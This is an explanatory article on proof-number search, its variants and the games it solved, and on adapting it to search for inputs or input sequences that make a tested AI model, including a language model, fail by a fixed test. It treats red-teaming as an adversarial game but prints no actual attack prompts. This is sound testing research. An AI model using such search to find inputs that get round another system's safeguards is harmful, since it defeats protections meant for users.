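# Proof-number search as a way to find inputs that defeat a learned system

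## What it means to search for inputs that defeat a model

Proof-number search, published by Allis, van der Meulen and van den Herik in 1994, is an algorithm for proving that one player in a two-player game can force a win. Its descendants have helped to solve checkers (a draw with best play on both sides) and have found checkmates more than a thousand moves long in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess (Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, 2012). A trained AI model can be the opponent in such a game. A tester chooses the inputs, the model replies, and the tester wins if the model fails. The search looks for a decisive input, meaning an input or a short series of them after which the model has failed by some fixed test. Nobody seems to have published a run of the algorithm against a language model, so much of what follows is about whether the idea would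 work there at all.

### Average and worst case

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system to reduce its average error over the examples. That average can become very small while the system still goes badly wrong on a few inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) trace the rare failures of language models to this averaging. They study failure probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, a range where random sampling becomes impractical. If a model fails once in a hundred million requests, a tester who tries a million random requests has about a one per cent chance of seeing a failure. A service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about ten failures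 daily if the requests are random, but hostile users choose theirs deliberately.

The best current models show a similar gap on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The prompts were developed from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the drop between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves, which are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

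Failures also cluster on particular inputs. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) ranked medical questions by how many of 34 models made a high-risk error on them. More than half of the models made such an error on each of the top 15 questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, 33 of them with a high-risk error. An overall accuracy score obscures these few questions by averaging them with many harmless ones.

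Average-case testing measures how often a system fails on a typical mix of inputs, while worst-case testing checks whether any input in a given set makes it fail. A system can do very well on average and still fail badly in the worst case, as strong Go programs did when much weaker opponents learned to beat them. In a survey of algorithms for testing autonomous systems in safety-critical uses, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) divide the tester's work into finding any failure, which they call falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Proof-number search is a falsification method, since it can establish that a failure exists but doesn't estimate how probable it is.

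### A game small enough to write out

A game tree is a diagram of all the ways a game can go. Each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. For a very small one, put four counters on a table. The tester removes one or two, the model removes one or two, and then, if any counters remain, the tester removes one or two again. The tester wins by taking the last counter and loses otherwise. There are five possible games:

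| Tester takes | Model takes | Tester takes | Result for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | loss (one counter remains) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | win |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | win |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | win |
| 2 | 2 | – | loss |

A count such as three wins out of five ignores who chooses each move. An and–or tree records this. A position where the tester moves is an OR node, because one winning move is enough. A position where the model replies is an AND node, because the tester has to win after every reply. Each node has one of three values, defined from the tester's side. "Win" means that the tester can force a win, "loss" means that the model can prevent one, and "unknown" means that the search has not yet looked far enough to tell. Kishimoto and colleagues count draws as losses.

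The values pass up from the bottom of the tree. Suppose the tester opens by taking one counter. If the model takes one, two are left and the tester takes both. If the model takes two, one is left and the tester takes it. The tester wins either way, so this AND node is a win. If the tester opens by taking two counters, the model can take the other two, and one reply that defeats the tester is enough to make the AND node a loss. The root is an OR node with one winning child, so it is a win.

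A forced win is a win that the tester can reach whatever the other side does. Suppose the tester makes a move a₁, the other side replies with r, and the tester makes a second move a₂. The tester has a forced win if ∃a₁ ∀r ∃a₂: win(a₁, r, a₂), which means there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins. A longer game only adds more alternations of "there is" and "for every".

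A forced win is proved by a proof tree, a smaller tree inside the full one that keeps one move at each OR node and every reply at each AND node. Here it has six of the eleven positions. It leaves out the whole branch in which the tester opens with two, and a search that looked at the other branch first would never need to open that one, because an OR node with one winning child is a win even if all its other children are still unknown. In a large game, nearly all of the reduction in search comes from this. Proof-number search exploits it by counting, at each node, how many unknown positions it would still have to settle to prove a win and how many to prove a loss.

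### How a player picks a move

A trained model is a policy, a rule that gives a move for each position, and it may be a bad one. A model that always takes one counter would lose to a tester who opens by taking two, although that opening does not force a win against a better player. So it can be easier to beat one model than to prove a win against every legal reply.

Language models are a more complicated case because the same model can yield different policies, depending on how its tokens are chosen. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores z into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

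*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 63.7 per cent for looking up the order, 20.2 for escalating the case, 14.2 for asking a question and 1.9 for denying the request. If the tester is looking for a denial, greedy decoding never produces one, however often the request is repeated, while sampling produces one about once in fifty tries at temperature 1 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2. Greedy decoding is repeatable only if the weights, the prompt and the numerical details of the computation stay the same, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a managed service can change some of those details without the user seeing it. In the and–or tree, strictly repeatable greedy decoding leaves one reply at each AND node, while sampling can leave many.

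The best-known alternative to proof-number search for choosing the tester's moves is Monte Carlo tree search. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Doe and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop of four steps. The program walks down the part of the tree it has already built, adds a new position at the bottom, plays the game out from there with random or semi-random moves, and passes the result back up to every position on the path. On the way down it usually picks the child with the largest value of v + C√(ln N / n), where v is the child's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant. The v term favours moves that have gone well, and the square root favours moves that the program has rarely tried. *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies the method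 to testing database systems.

Averages can mislead, though. If both sides in the counter game move at random, the tester wins 75 per cent of the games that open with one counter and 50 per cent of those that open with two. Against best play, the true figures are 100 and 0. The averages move towards the true values as the tree grows, but Kowalski and colleagues warn that in tactical games, where few lines of play win, they may move too slowly to stop the program from picking the wrong move.

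### One input, a script, a strategy

People use the word "attack" for several things. The simplest is one altered input, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels that an image classifier then mislabels. The tester makes only one move, so this is hardly a game. An attack can also be a fixed series of inputs, which the tester writes beforehand and sends in order, regardless of the replies. Finding such a series is much harder than finding a single bad input, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in its account of black-box safety validation. With ten possible inputs at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible series. In an adaptive strategy, the tester picks each input after seeing the last reply.

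The counter game shows that the last two differ. No script is certain to win it. "One, then two" fails if the model takes two, because only one counter is left. "One, then one" loses if the model takes one. Any script that opens with two loses if the model takes two. The tester can still force a win, but only by seeing the model's reply before choosing the last move.

*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical case. A controller runs the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway, and it must trigger a camera whenever a car on the farm road races off the moment its light turns green. To test the camera, the tester has to produce such a start. The specification requires the light to turn green eventually but does not fix the moment, so the tester needs a strategy that adapts to the lights, because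 no schedule of car signals prepared in advance is sure to work. The tester signals no car until the highway has a green light, then signals a waiting car until the farm road's light turns green, and withdraws the car at once. A controller that does not then take a picture is faulty. On a software component from a real satellite, strategies of this kind reached behaviour that needs complicated input sequences, which random tests were unlikely to produce.

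Bloem and colleagues credit Yannakakis with the observation that this sort of testing is a game in which the tester tries to reveal faults and the system tries to hide them. In *Tester versus Bug*, van den Bos and Stoelinga (2018) define the game formally. A strategy is a function from the history so far to the next action, and it is winning if every game that can result is a win, however the other side plays. They also raise an objection to their own framework, which is that a real system is not an enemy, so requiring a win against the worst possible replies is too pessimistic. The objection also applies to learned models, because a tester who demands a win against every conceivable reply may overlook a failure that the actual model would readily produce. The choice of reply set, meaning the replies that the search counts at an AND node, therefore matters a great deal.

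### What a proof adds to a failure rate

Suppose a script makes a model fail in 98 of 100 trials. That is a serious finding and enough for many purposes, but the tester still doesn't know what to do about the other two trials, or whether the rate will hold next week under slightly different sampling. A proof gives an answer to every reply in the reply set, including the rare ones. Anyone can check it by walking through the proof tree, without trusting the program that found it. Kishimoto and colleagues make the same distinction between game programs, where a solver has to find a move that is "provably best", while a tournament program needs only one that is "probably best".

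The gain may be larger when the search finds no way to force a failure. A disproof shows that no permitted choice of inputs can force a failure against the replies in the reply set, which a run of trials cannot show even if none of them fails. A thousand random trials would miss a failure with a probability of 0.2 per cent per trial about one time in seven.

Searching an and–or tree this way requires a yes-or-no goal and a finite tree. Every ending must be either a win or a loss, and some judge (a person, a program or another model) must be able to tell which. The number of inputs, replies and turns must also be limited. In checkers, the rules determine who has won, and the board allows a limited number of positions. A language model's answer, however, can be slightly misleading, or harmful to one reader and useful to another. The number of possible answers is also very large. With a vocabulary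 of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count nearly 10⁹⁴ possible replies of just twenty tokens.

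## How proof-number search works

### From conspiracy numbers to proof numbers

Most game programs of the 1980s rated a position with a number, such as +1 for a lead of one pawn in chess. The program looked some moves ahead and estimated the value of each position it reached there, called a leaf. It then passed the estimates back up the tree by minimax, taking the highest value where it was to move and the lowest where its opponent was. If changing one leaf would raise the value at the root from +1 to +3, there is little reason to trust the +1, but it is much more reliable if five leaves in different branches would all have to change.

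David McAllester turned this idea into a measure in *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988). A conspiracy number is the smallest number of leaves that would have to change their values, or "conspire", to shift the root by a given amount. McAllester's procedure grows the tree to make these numbers as large as possible and stops once they pass a preset limit, because the root value is then unlikely to change. The method did well in tactical chess positions, but Allis (1994) reports in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* that it failed in a tournament program when a colleague compared it with alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta, the standard method of chess programs, examines the tree to a set depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Conspiracy numbers also required a lot of bookkeeping at every node.

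In *Proof-number search*, Allis, van der Meulen and van den Herik (1994) kept the idea of counting leaves but used it to find the true value of the game rather than a reliable estimate. Because the only possible results are win and loss, each node needs just two counts, which saves much of the memory. Kishimoto and colleagues trace the first use of these two counts to Allis's 1988 analysis of Connect Four, which still used the older name for them.

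### The two numbers

Take a partly explored and–or tree with some open leaves, positions whose value the search does not yet know. A proof set is a set of open leaves that would make the root a win if every one of them turned out to be a win. The proof number is the size of the smallest proof set. The disproof number is the size of the smallest set of open leaves that would make the root a loss if they all turned out to be losses. Every node has its own pair of numbers, which refer to the part of the tree below it:

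| Node | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Won leaf | 0 | ∞ |
| Lost leaf | ∞ | 0 |
| Open leaf | 1 | 1 |
| OR node (tester to move) | smallest among the children | sum over the children |
| AND node (model to reply) | sum over the children | smallest among the children |

A won leaf needs no more work to prove, and no amount of work can disprove it, hence 0 and infinity. An open leaf gets 1 and 1 because settling that one leaf would be enough either way. At an OR node the tester needs only one good input, so the cheapest child sets the proof number, but a disproof has to refute all the inputs and their costs add up. At an AND node the model needs only one good reply, so the two rules change places. Infinity plus anything is infinity, and a minimum ignores it as long as some other child has a finite number. (The sums are exact only if the branches never meet. When two orders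 of moves lead to the same position, the rules count it twice.)

Both numbers are optimistic, because an open leaf counts as 1 even if settling it will take a million further positions. Allis justifies this by assuming that the searcher knows nothing about any particular leaf's chance of being a win, and that this chance is the same throughout the tree. The leaves in a small set are then more likely to all have the values needed than the leaves in a large one. If each leaf independently had an even chance of being a win, both leaves in a proof set of two would be wins one time in four, while all the leaves in a proof set of ten would be wins about one time in a thousand. A program that knows something about its leaves can start them at values other than 1.

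### Which leaf to expand

The search never has to choose between working on a proof and working on a disproof, because some leaf always serves both. Allis proves this from the bottom of the tree upwards. For a single open leaf, the smallest proof set and the smallest disproof set both consist of that leaf, so they overlap. At an AND node, a smallest disproof set comes from just one child, since one good reply by the model disproves the node. A smallest proof set includes a smallest proof set for every child, including that one, so if the two sets overlap in that child, they also overlap at the AND node. The same argument holds for an OR node with the two kinds of set exchanged, so the sets overlap at every level up to the root.

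A leaf in the overlap is a most-proving node. If it is a win, the root's proof number falls by one, and if it is a loss, the root's disproof number falls by one. To find such a leaf, the program walks down from the root, taking the child with the smallest proof number at each OR node and the child with the smallest disproof number at each AND node. It can break ties arbitrarily.

Kishimoto and colleagues divide each round of the algorithm into four phases:

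1. Selection: the program walks down to a most-proving node.
2. Expansion: it adds a child for every legal move there.
3. Evaluation: it checks whether each child is a win, a loss or still open, and gives it its starting numbers.
4. Update: it recomputes the numbers on the path back to the root.

The rounds continue until the root's proof number or disproof number reaches 0, or until time or memory runs out. Kishimoto and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search goes through the same four phases but uses average results instead of proof and disproof numbers.

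A program can evaluate a position when it creates it or only when the search selects it. Allis evaluates every child on creation because this solves more trees within the same memory, but thinks the later check may be better where evaluation is slow. That may well be the case for a tester who has to consult a judge about each output.

### A search from start to finish

Suppose the tester can begin with input A or input B. The model has two possible replies to A, both open. It has three possible replies to B, of which two lose the game for the model and one is open. A and B are AND nodes because the model moves next, so A has a proof number of 1 + 1 = 2 and a disproof number of min(1, 1) = 1. B has a proof number of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and a disproof number of min(∞, ∞, 1) = 1. The root is an OR node, with a proof number of min(2, 1) = 1 and a disproof number of 1 + 1 = 2.

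The program goes from the root to B, which has the smaller proof number. It then goes to the open reply, because the other two replies have infinite disproof numbers. This leaf is the most-proving node. The table shows one way the search might continue, with the proof number first in each pair.

| Round | Leaf expanded | What the program finds there | A | B | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
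| 1 | B's open reply | two further inputs, C and D, both open | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | C | three open replies | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | D | three open replies | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | A's first reply | a single input, which loses | ∞, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 5 | C's first reply | a winning input | ∞, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 6 | C's second reply | a winning input | ∞, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | C's third reply | a winning input | ∞, 0 | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ |

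B's proof number starts at 1 but is 3 after round 3, because the tester must then beat three replies whether it continues with C or with D. A's proof number is only 2, so the program switches to A. In round 4 it finds that the model's first reply there defeats the tester, which makes A a loss. The search returns to B, where C and D are tied, and takes C because it comes first. The tester beats all three replies to C, which proves the root.

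The proof tree contains input B, the model's three replies to it, input C after the third reply, and a winning input after each of the three replies to C. The search never had to settle D or the model's second reply to A, although the model might have had a great many continuations after that reply.

The program can also take a shortcut in round 2. C's numbers change from 1, 1 to 3, 1, but the position above it keeps its old pair, because D still has a proof number of 1 and C's disproof number has not changed. Nothing further up can change either, so the program can stop updating there and start the next selection from that position. Allis found that this reduces the number of positions the program moves through each round from the full depth of the tree to a nearly constant number.

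### When the tree no longer fits in memory

The plain algorithm keeps the whole tree in memory, and it usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Deleting settled branches helps a little. The search no longer needs them once it has updated the parent, because a won branch adds 0 to a sum and has no effect on a minimum, and the same holds for a lost branch with the proof and disproof numbers exchanged. But those branches also contain the tester's winning inputs, so if someone wants to see the strategy at the end, the program has to save it elsewhere or work it out again.

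The most widely used remedy is Ayumu Nagai's depth-first proof-number search, or df-pn, which exploits the tendency of a search to stay in one branch for a long time. Kishimoto and colleagues give the example of an OR node whose five children have proof numbers of 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8. The program searches the fourth child because it has the smallest number. As long as that number does not exceed 5, the second-smallest, no other child can be a better choice, so the program does not need to go back up and compare them. It can give the fourth child a threshold of 5 + 1 = 6 and search below it until its proof number reaches 6.

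The best branch can also change higher up in the tree, so the thresholds have to take the ancestors into account. Let pt and dt be the thresholds for the proof number pn and the disproof number dn. When the program moves from an OR node p to its best child c, and pn₂ is the second-smallest proof number among the children, it sets:

pt(c) = min(pt(p), pn₂ + 1)

dt(c) = dt(p) − dn(p) + dn(c)

Under the first formula, the program returns from c to p when a sibling has a smaller proof number than c or when p reaches its own proof threshold. The second formula lets c's disproof number rise until p reaches its disproof threshold. For example, if p's disproof number is 9 and its threshold is 12, a child with a disproof number of 2 can rise to 5 before the program must return, because p's disproof number is the sum of its children's and rises by the same 3. At an AND node, proof and disproof numbers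 swap roles in the formulas. Both thresholds are infinite at the root, so only a proof or a disproof can end the search there.

In the worked example, B would begin with a proof threshold of 3, one more than A's proof number. Rounds 1 to 3 would take place below B without updating the root, and the program would return when B's number reached 3, the same point at which the plain algorithm switched to A. Nagai proved that df-pn always selects a most-proving node, and Kishimoto and Mueller, in *An Update on Game Tree Research*, add the condition that the search space must be a tree. To illustrate the saving, they note that when a leaf is a hundred steps below the root, plain search may have to revisit a hundred positions to add one.

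Df-pn needs to store only the current path and the children of the positions on it. In practice, programs also keep a fixed-size table of the numbers they have already computed. When the table fills up, they commonly discard the entries with the smallest subtrees, since these take the least work to recompute. Kishimoto and Mueller put the repeated work at about 30 per cent in Go and shogi. If the table is much too small and two branches are about equally promising, the program can keep switching between them, overwriting each branch's results with the other's. Setting the threshold slightly higher, for instance a few per cent above pn₂, keeps the program in each branch for longer.

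Allis proposed a different remedy, called PN², which uses one proof-number search inside another. Whenever the outer search evaluates a position, it starts an inner search there, which may grow as large as the outer tree at that moment. The program keeps the resulting numbers and discards the inner tree. If the outer tree grows to N nodes, the inner searches examine about 1 + 2 + … + N nodes, or roughly N²/2, while memory never holds more than about 2N. With room for a million nodes, PN² can therefore examine about 125 billion. Much of this work is repetition, and in Allis's experiments on the board games awari and draughts, PN² examined on average three times as many nodes as plain proof-number search to solve the same problem.

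van den Herik and Winands, in *Proof-Number Search and its Variants*, compared four methods on 488 won positions from Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to join all their pieces into one group. They allowed every method 50 million nodes. PDS in the table is the immediate predecessor of df-pn, and the last two columns cover the 314 positions that all four methods solved.

| Method | Positions solved | Nodes examined (millions) | Time (minutes) |
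|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta | 383 | 1,712 | 370 |
| Plain proof-number search | 356 | 90 | 14 |
| PN² | 470 | 139 | 19 |
| PDS | 473 | 118 | 116 |

Plain proof-number search examined the fewest nodes on these 314 positions, about a nineteenth as many as alpha-beta. It still solved fewer positions overall than alpha-beta, which van den Herik and Winands attributed to memory limits. PN² and PDS each solved over a hundred more positions than plain search, although PDS took about six times as long as PN² on the 314 shared positions. These are endgames from a single game, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

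### Long proofs with few leaves

Proof-number search has no fixed depth. Fixed-depth search relies on short wins being easier to find than long ones, which isn't true in many games. A player in check has only a few legal moves, so a long series of checks can be easier to analyse than two quiet moves with thirty replies each. Kishimoto and colleagues describe proof-number search as "simplest-first", where simple means that few leaves remain to be settled.

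Suppose that one input leaves the model a single reply at each of the next twenty turns. A second input leaves it thirty replies, and the tester can beat every one of them on the next move. The forced line has a proof number of 1 as long as some continuation at its end is open, while the other branch has a proof number of 30 once the search has expanded it. The program therefore follows the forced line to the end. If it wins there, it reports a twenty-turn win without finding the two-turn win. Kishimoto and Mueller confirm that the method guarantees neither a short win nor a small proof tree, because proof numbers include only the work that remains, not the work already done. A tester who wants a short series of inputs has to limit its length separately.

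Give-away chess suits this preference unusually well. A player wins by running out of legal moves, usually by losing all their pieces, and captures are compulsory. Allis and Barney Pell wrote a program for it that relied on proof-number search alone, with the number of available moves as a rough measure of difficulty. The program won all but three of several dozen games against people. Most games ended with a line in which the opponent had to capture a piece on every move until the program had none left. Such a line can last 32 plies (a ply is one move by one player).

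The method does worse when every position offers about the same number of moves and wins do not turn up early, because the proof and disproof numbers then hardly differ between branches. If the number of moves is also large, as in Go, the search can become breadth-first, examining everything at one depth before going deeper. Kishimoto and Mueller consider it even worse when the numbers are misleading. This happens when there are many forcing moves that all fail, and the only winning move is a quiet one that leaves the opponent many replies. The program tries the forcing moves first because their proof numbers are low.

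### What the method has solved

Proof-number search had an early success with Go-Moku, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of 15 by 15 lines and the first to get five in a row wins. Japanese professionals had maintained for decades that Black, who moves first, can always win. Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens proved this for two versions of the rules in *Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search*. Their program investigated 5.3 million positions for one version and 6.3 million for the other. The finished proofs contain 138,790 and 153,284 of those positions, less than 3% in each case, and run to a depth of 35 plies.

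These are small totals for a game with more than 200 moves available in most positions, and proof-number search was only partly responsible for them. A second technique looked for series of threats that Black could carry out regardless of White's replies. To do this quickly, it let White make all the direct defensive moves at once. If Black still won, the same series would win against any single defence. When the program could find such a series, it took about a tenth of a second. This technique could miss wins in which Black's moves depend on White's replies. On 12 test positions, the threat search alone missed three wins, and the combination with proof-number search found all of them.

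Outside these threat sequences, the program considered at most ten moves for Black in most positions. This cannot produce a false proof, because Black needs only one winning move. However, any search that leaves out some of the opponent's replies risks a false proof, since an omitted reply might have saved the game. The program therefore dropped a White reply only if it had no bearing on Black's threatened win, which still left between 10 and 50 replies. Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens later checked the merged solution trees, partly to make sure that this selection had been correct.

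Checkers is a much harder game, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2005) reported that neither alpha-beta nor proof-number search was effective on it alone, and combined the two. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes the completed proof. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A managing program then kept the master copy of the proof and used proof-number search to choose the positions that most needed an answer, several hundred at a time, so that about 50 computers always had work. Each computer tried alpha-beta first, usually for about 15 seconds, then df-pn for up to 100 seconds if the result was still unproven.

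Proving that the game is a draw requires showing both that Black can avoid losing and that White can. The work began in 1989, with a pause of several years, and the last stage took around 10¹⁴ calculations. The stored proof has only about ten million positions, because the complete tree would have filled many tens of terabytes. Anyone who follows a line past the stored part has to wait about two minutes while the program recomputes the rest. This makes the proof less convenient to check than the Go-Moku proofs, though Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues had some of the computations independently verified.

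Shogi checkmate puzzles show most clearly how deep proof-number search can go. The attacker must give check with every move, so the defender seldom has many legal replies. This lets programs based on proof numbers find mates of more than a thousand moves, which no fixed-depth search could approach. Similar depth should not be expected in ordinary shogi positions, where the defender is free to do other things. Related programs have solved Fanorona, a traditional game from Madagascar, and many openings of Hex on small boards. Outside games, Heifets and Jurisica used the method in 2012 to plan how to make a molecule from simpler ones.

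For a long time it was hard to speed the search up with more computers. The algorithm selects one particular leaf to expand at each step, so extra processors either wait or work on leaves that may turn out not to matter. In 2012, Kishimoto and colleagues listed this as an open problem and doubted that the parallel versions then available would scale well. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, November 2025) presents a version that does scale well, tested on Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game that starts with a number of spots on a sheet. Players take turns drawing a curve between two spots, or from a spot back to itself, without crossing any other curve, and then put a new spot on it. No spot can have more than three curve ends, and the first player who cannot move loses. The rules are short, but the proof by hand for six spots took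 49 pages.

Their program has two levels, like PN². A master process keeps the main tree and assigns its leaves to groups of processors, and each group searches its leaf with a parallel form of df-pn. On the game with 47 spots, df-pn took nearly five hours on a single processor core. With 1,024 cores and a simple rule for ordering moves, the new program was 332.9 times faster, taking less than a minute. Without the rule, the speedup was 208.7 times. The best earlier method they tested on the same problem had a speedup of about 21 times.

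Much of the gain came from the groups sharing results as they found them. Sprouts positions often split into separate regions, and a region's value can be reused wherever that region reappears. A simpler version of the program without sharing scaled very poorly. Čížek and colleagues argue that the design should carry over to other games, but concede that Sprouts has an advantage because the program generates new positions rather slowly, which leaves time to synchronise. A tested model that takes a second or more to reply would be slower still, so communication between machines should not be the bottleneck, although nobody has measured this.

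The program solved 42 previously unsolved starting positions, 32 with the sequential version and 10 with the parallel one, bringing the number of known results to 89. The hardest took 24 days on 512 cores. All of them agree with a 1991 conjecture that the first player wins exactly when the number of spots leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by 6.

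## Putting the tested model in the opponent's place

A proof in Go-Moku or checkers holds against any opponent, but a tester usually cares about one in particular, the model being tested. The tester can leave the algorithm unchanged and only has to decide which replies the AND nodes contain. That decision changes what a proof means and how much the proof numbers help.

A result for one reply set sometimes settles another. If a strategy beats every reply in a large set, it also beats every reply in a smaller set inside it, so proofs carry over from large sets to small ones. Disproofs carry over the other way. If a model can avoid failing with only a few replies to choose from, it can also avoid failing when it has more. (Both rules assume the same inputs and the same judge.)

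### Every legal reply

A strategy that wins against every legal reply would also beat a perfect player, so it reveals no fault in the tested model. In the counter game, a tester who opens by taking one counter wins against every opponent, so a model that loses this way has made no mistake.

The search can still be used to find the model's mistakes in games it has already lost. The tester runs one search from a position where the model was to move and another from the position after its move. If the tester had a forced win only after the move, the model missed a reply that would have saved the game. Suppose the tester opens by taking two counters. The model could take the other two and win, so the tester has no forced win. If the model takes only one, the tester takes the last counter and wins, so taking one was the mistake. Checking the model's moves backward from the end of the game leads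 to the mistake that decided it. If there is no such mistake, the model's position was lost from the start.

Each verdict requires a complete disproof and a complete proof, so this is practical for endgames and small games but not for the opening of a large game. It is also of little use for language models, because they can reply with any text, and some possible reply is nearly always acceptable. If the failure is harmful advice, for example, the model can refuse at every turn. The tester therefore has no forced win against all possible replies, and no search is needed to show that any failure was avoidable.

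### One reply for each input

Suppose the reply set contains only the model's greedy reply and, for now, that the same conversation always produces the same reply. The tester can find that reply by running the model, as attackers of Go programs have done by simulating the victim inside their own search. Game researchers call a related approach opponent-model search. Hsu (2017), in *Selected advanced topics*, describes a version in which the program uses its own evaluation for its own moves and the opponent's evaluation for the opponent's moves. Hsu's main reservation is that the program needs precise knowledge of the opponent. A tester who can run the model has that knowledge, but needs one model call for each input.

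The proof numbers then stop being useful. Each AND node has a single child, so it takes its child's proof and disproof numbers unchanged. An OR node takes the smallest proof number among its children, which is 1 if some are open and none is won. Every node without a proven result, from the leaves up, therefore has a proof number of 1. Disproof numbers add up at each OR node, so an unresolved node's disproof number is just the number of open leaves below it.

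Suppose the tester can choose from 30 inputs at each turn, and each step consists of an input and the model's reply. After the first expansion, the root has 30 open leaves and a disproof number of 30. The second expansion replaces one of those leaves with 30 new ones, which raises the disproof number to 59. After k expansions, if no conversation has ended, the disproof number is 29k + 1, and the root and every branch still have a proof number of 1.

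The program chooses between inputs by their proof numbers, which are now all tied. It uses disproof numbers only to choose between replies, and each input has just one reply. The rule for breaking ties therefore determines the whole search. If the program takes the first of the tied children, as Kishimoto and colleagues assume in their survey, it tries the first input, then the first input on the next turn, and so on down a single line. Without a limit on the number of turns, it may never return to try the other inputs.

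Even with a limit, this can be very wasteful. Suppose a conversation can have up to five turns, and the model fails after two if the tester starts with the second input on the list and follows it with the right one. The program first tries every conversation that begins with the first input. If none of these makes the model fail, the program makes up to 837,990 model calls before it finds the failure. A breadth-first search needs at most 930, enough to try every conversation of one or two turns. At one call per second, that is about a quarter of an hour instead of nearly ten days.

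Df-pn also dives into the first child. It gives that child a proof threshold of 2, one more than the smallest proof number among the others. Since the child's proof number can only be 1, 0 or infinity, the program stays there until it has found a win or tried everything below that child. Kishimoto and colleagues describe a common refinement that sets a leaf's initial numbers from the number of moves available there, but this doesn't help either. The proof number still starts at 1 where the tester is to move, and it also starts at 1 where the model is to move, because the model has only one available reply.

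Breaking ties at random would spread the search over more branches, and breaking them by depth would turn it into breadth-first search. The tester can also restore some guidance by starting each leaf with an estimate of how hard it is to win from there. The game has become a one-player puzzle, and without such estimates proof-number search has no advantage over ordinary methods for solving one.

The results are still easy to interpret. A proof is a single sequence of inputs, and anyone with the same deterministic model can check it by sending the inputs in order. A disproof requires trying every sequence within the limits. With 30 possible inputs at each of five turns, this takes about 25 million model calls, or more than nine months at one call per second.

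### The same prompt, a different reply

Hosted language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

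The same request to a language model can produce slightly different scores at different times because the server groups many users' requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Users can't control how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in scores can reverse them, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A common explanation was that the many processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found this largely irrelevant, because a language model's computations normally give identical results when they run twice on identical data. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens.

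These differences have more chances to affect a long answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models under 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size. They ran one of the models, which was trained to reason at length before answering, on a set of competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding. Its accuracy across the set-ups had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

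Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect one token at a time. They ran a small model over 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 320 places with bfloat16 and in 45 with float16, a more precise 16-bit format. It never changed with 32-bit numbers. Even low rates matter because one changed token can alter everything after it. When models wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent differed somewhere between the two conditions.

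A quick check for repeatability can wrongly suggest that a model is deterministic if it covers only some text lengths and batch sizes. In one bfloat16 test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no variation for texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens they found none in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 or 16 the gap between the two highest scores changed at more than half of the steps.

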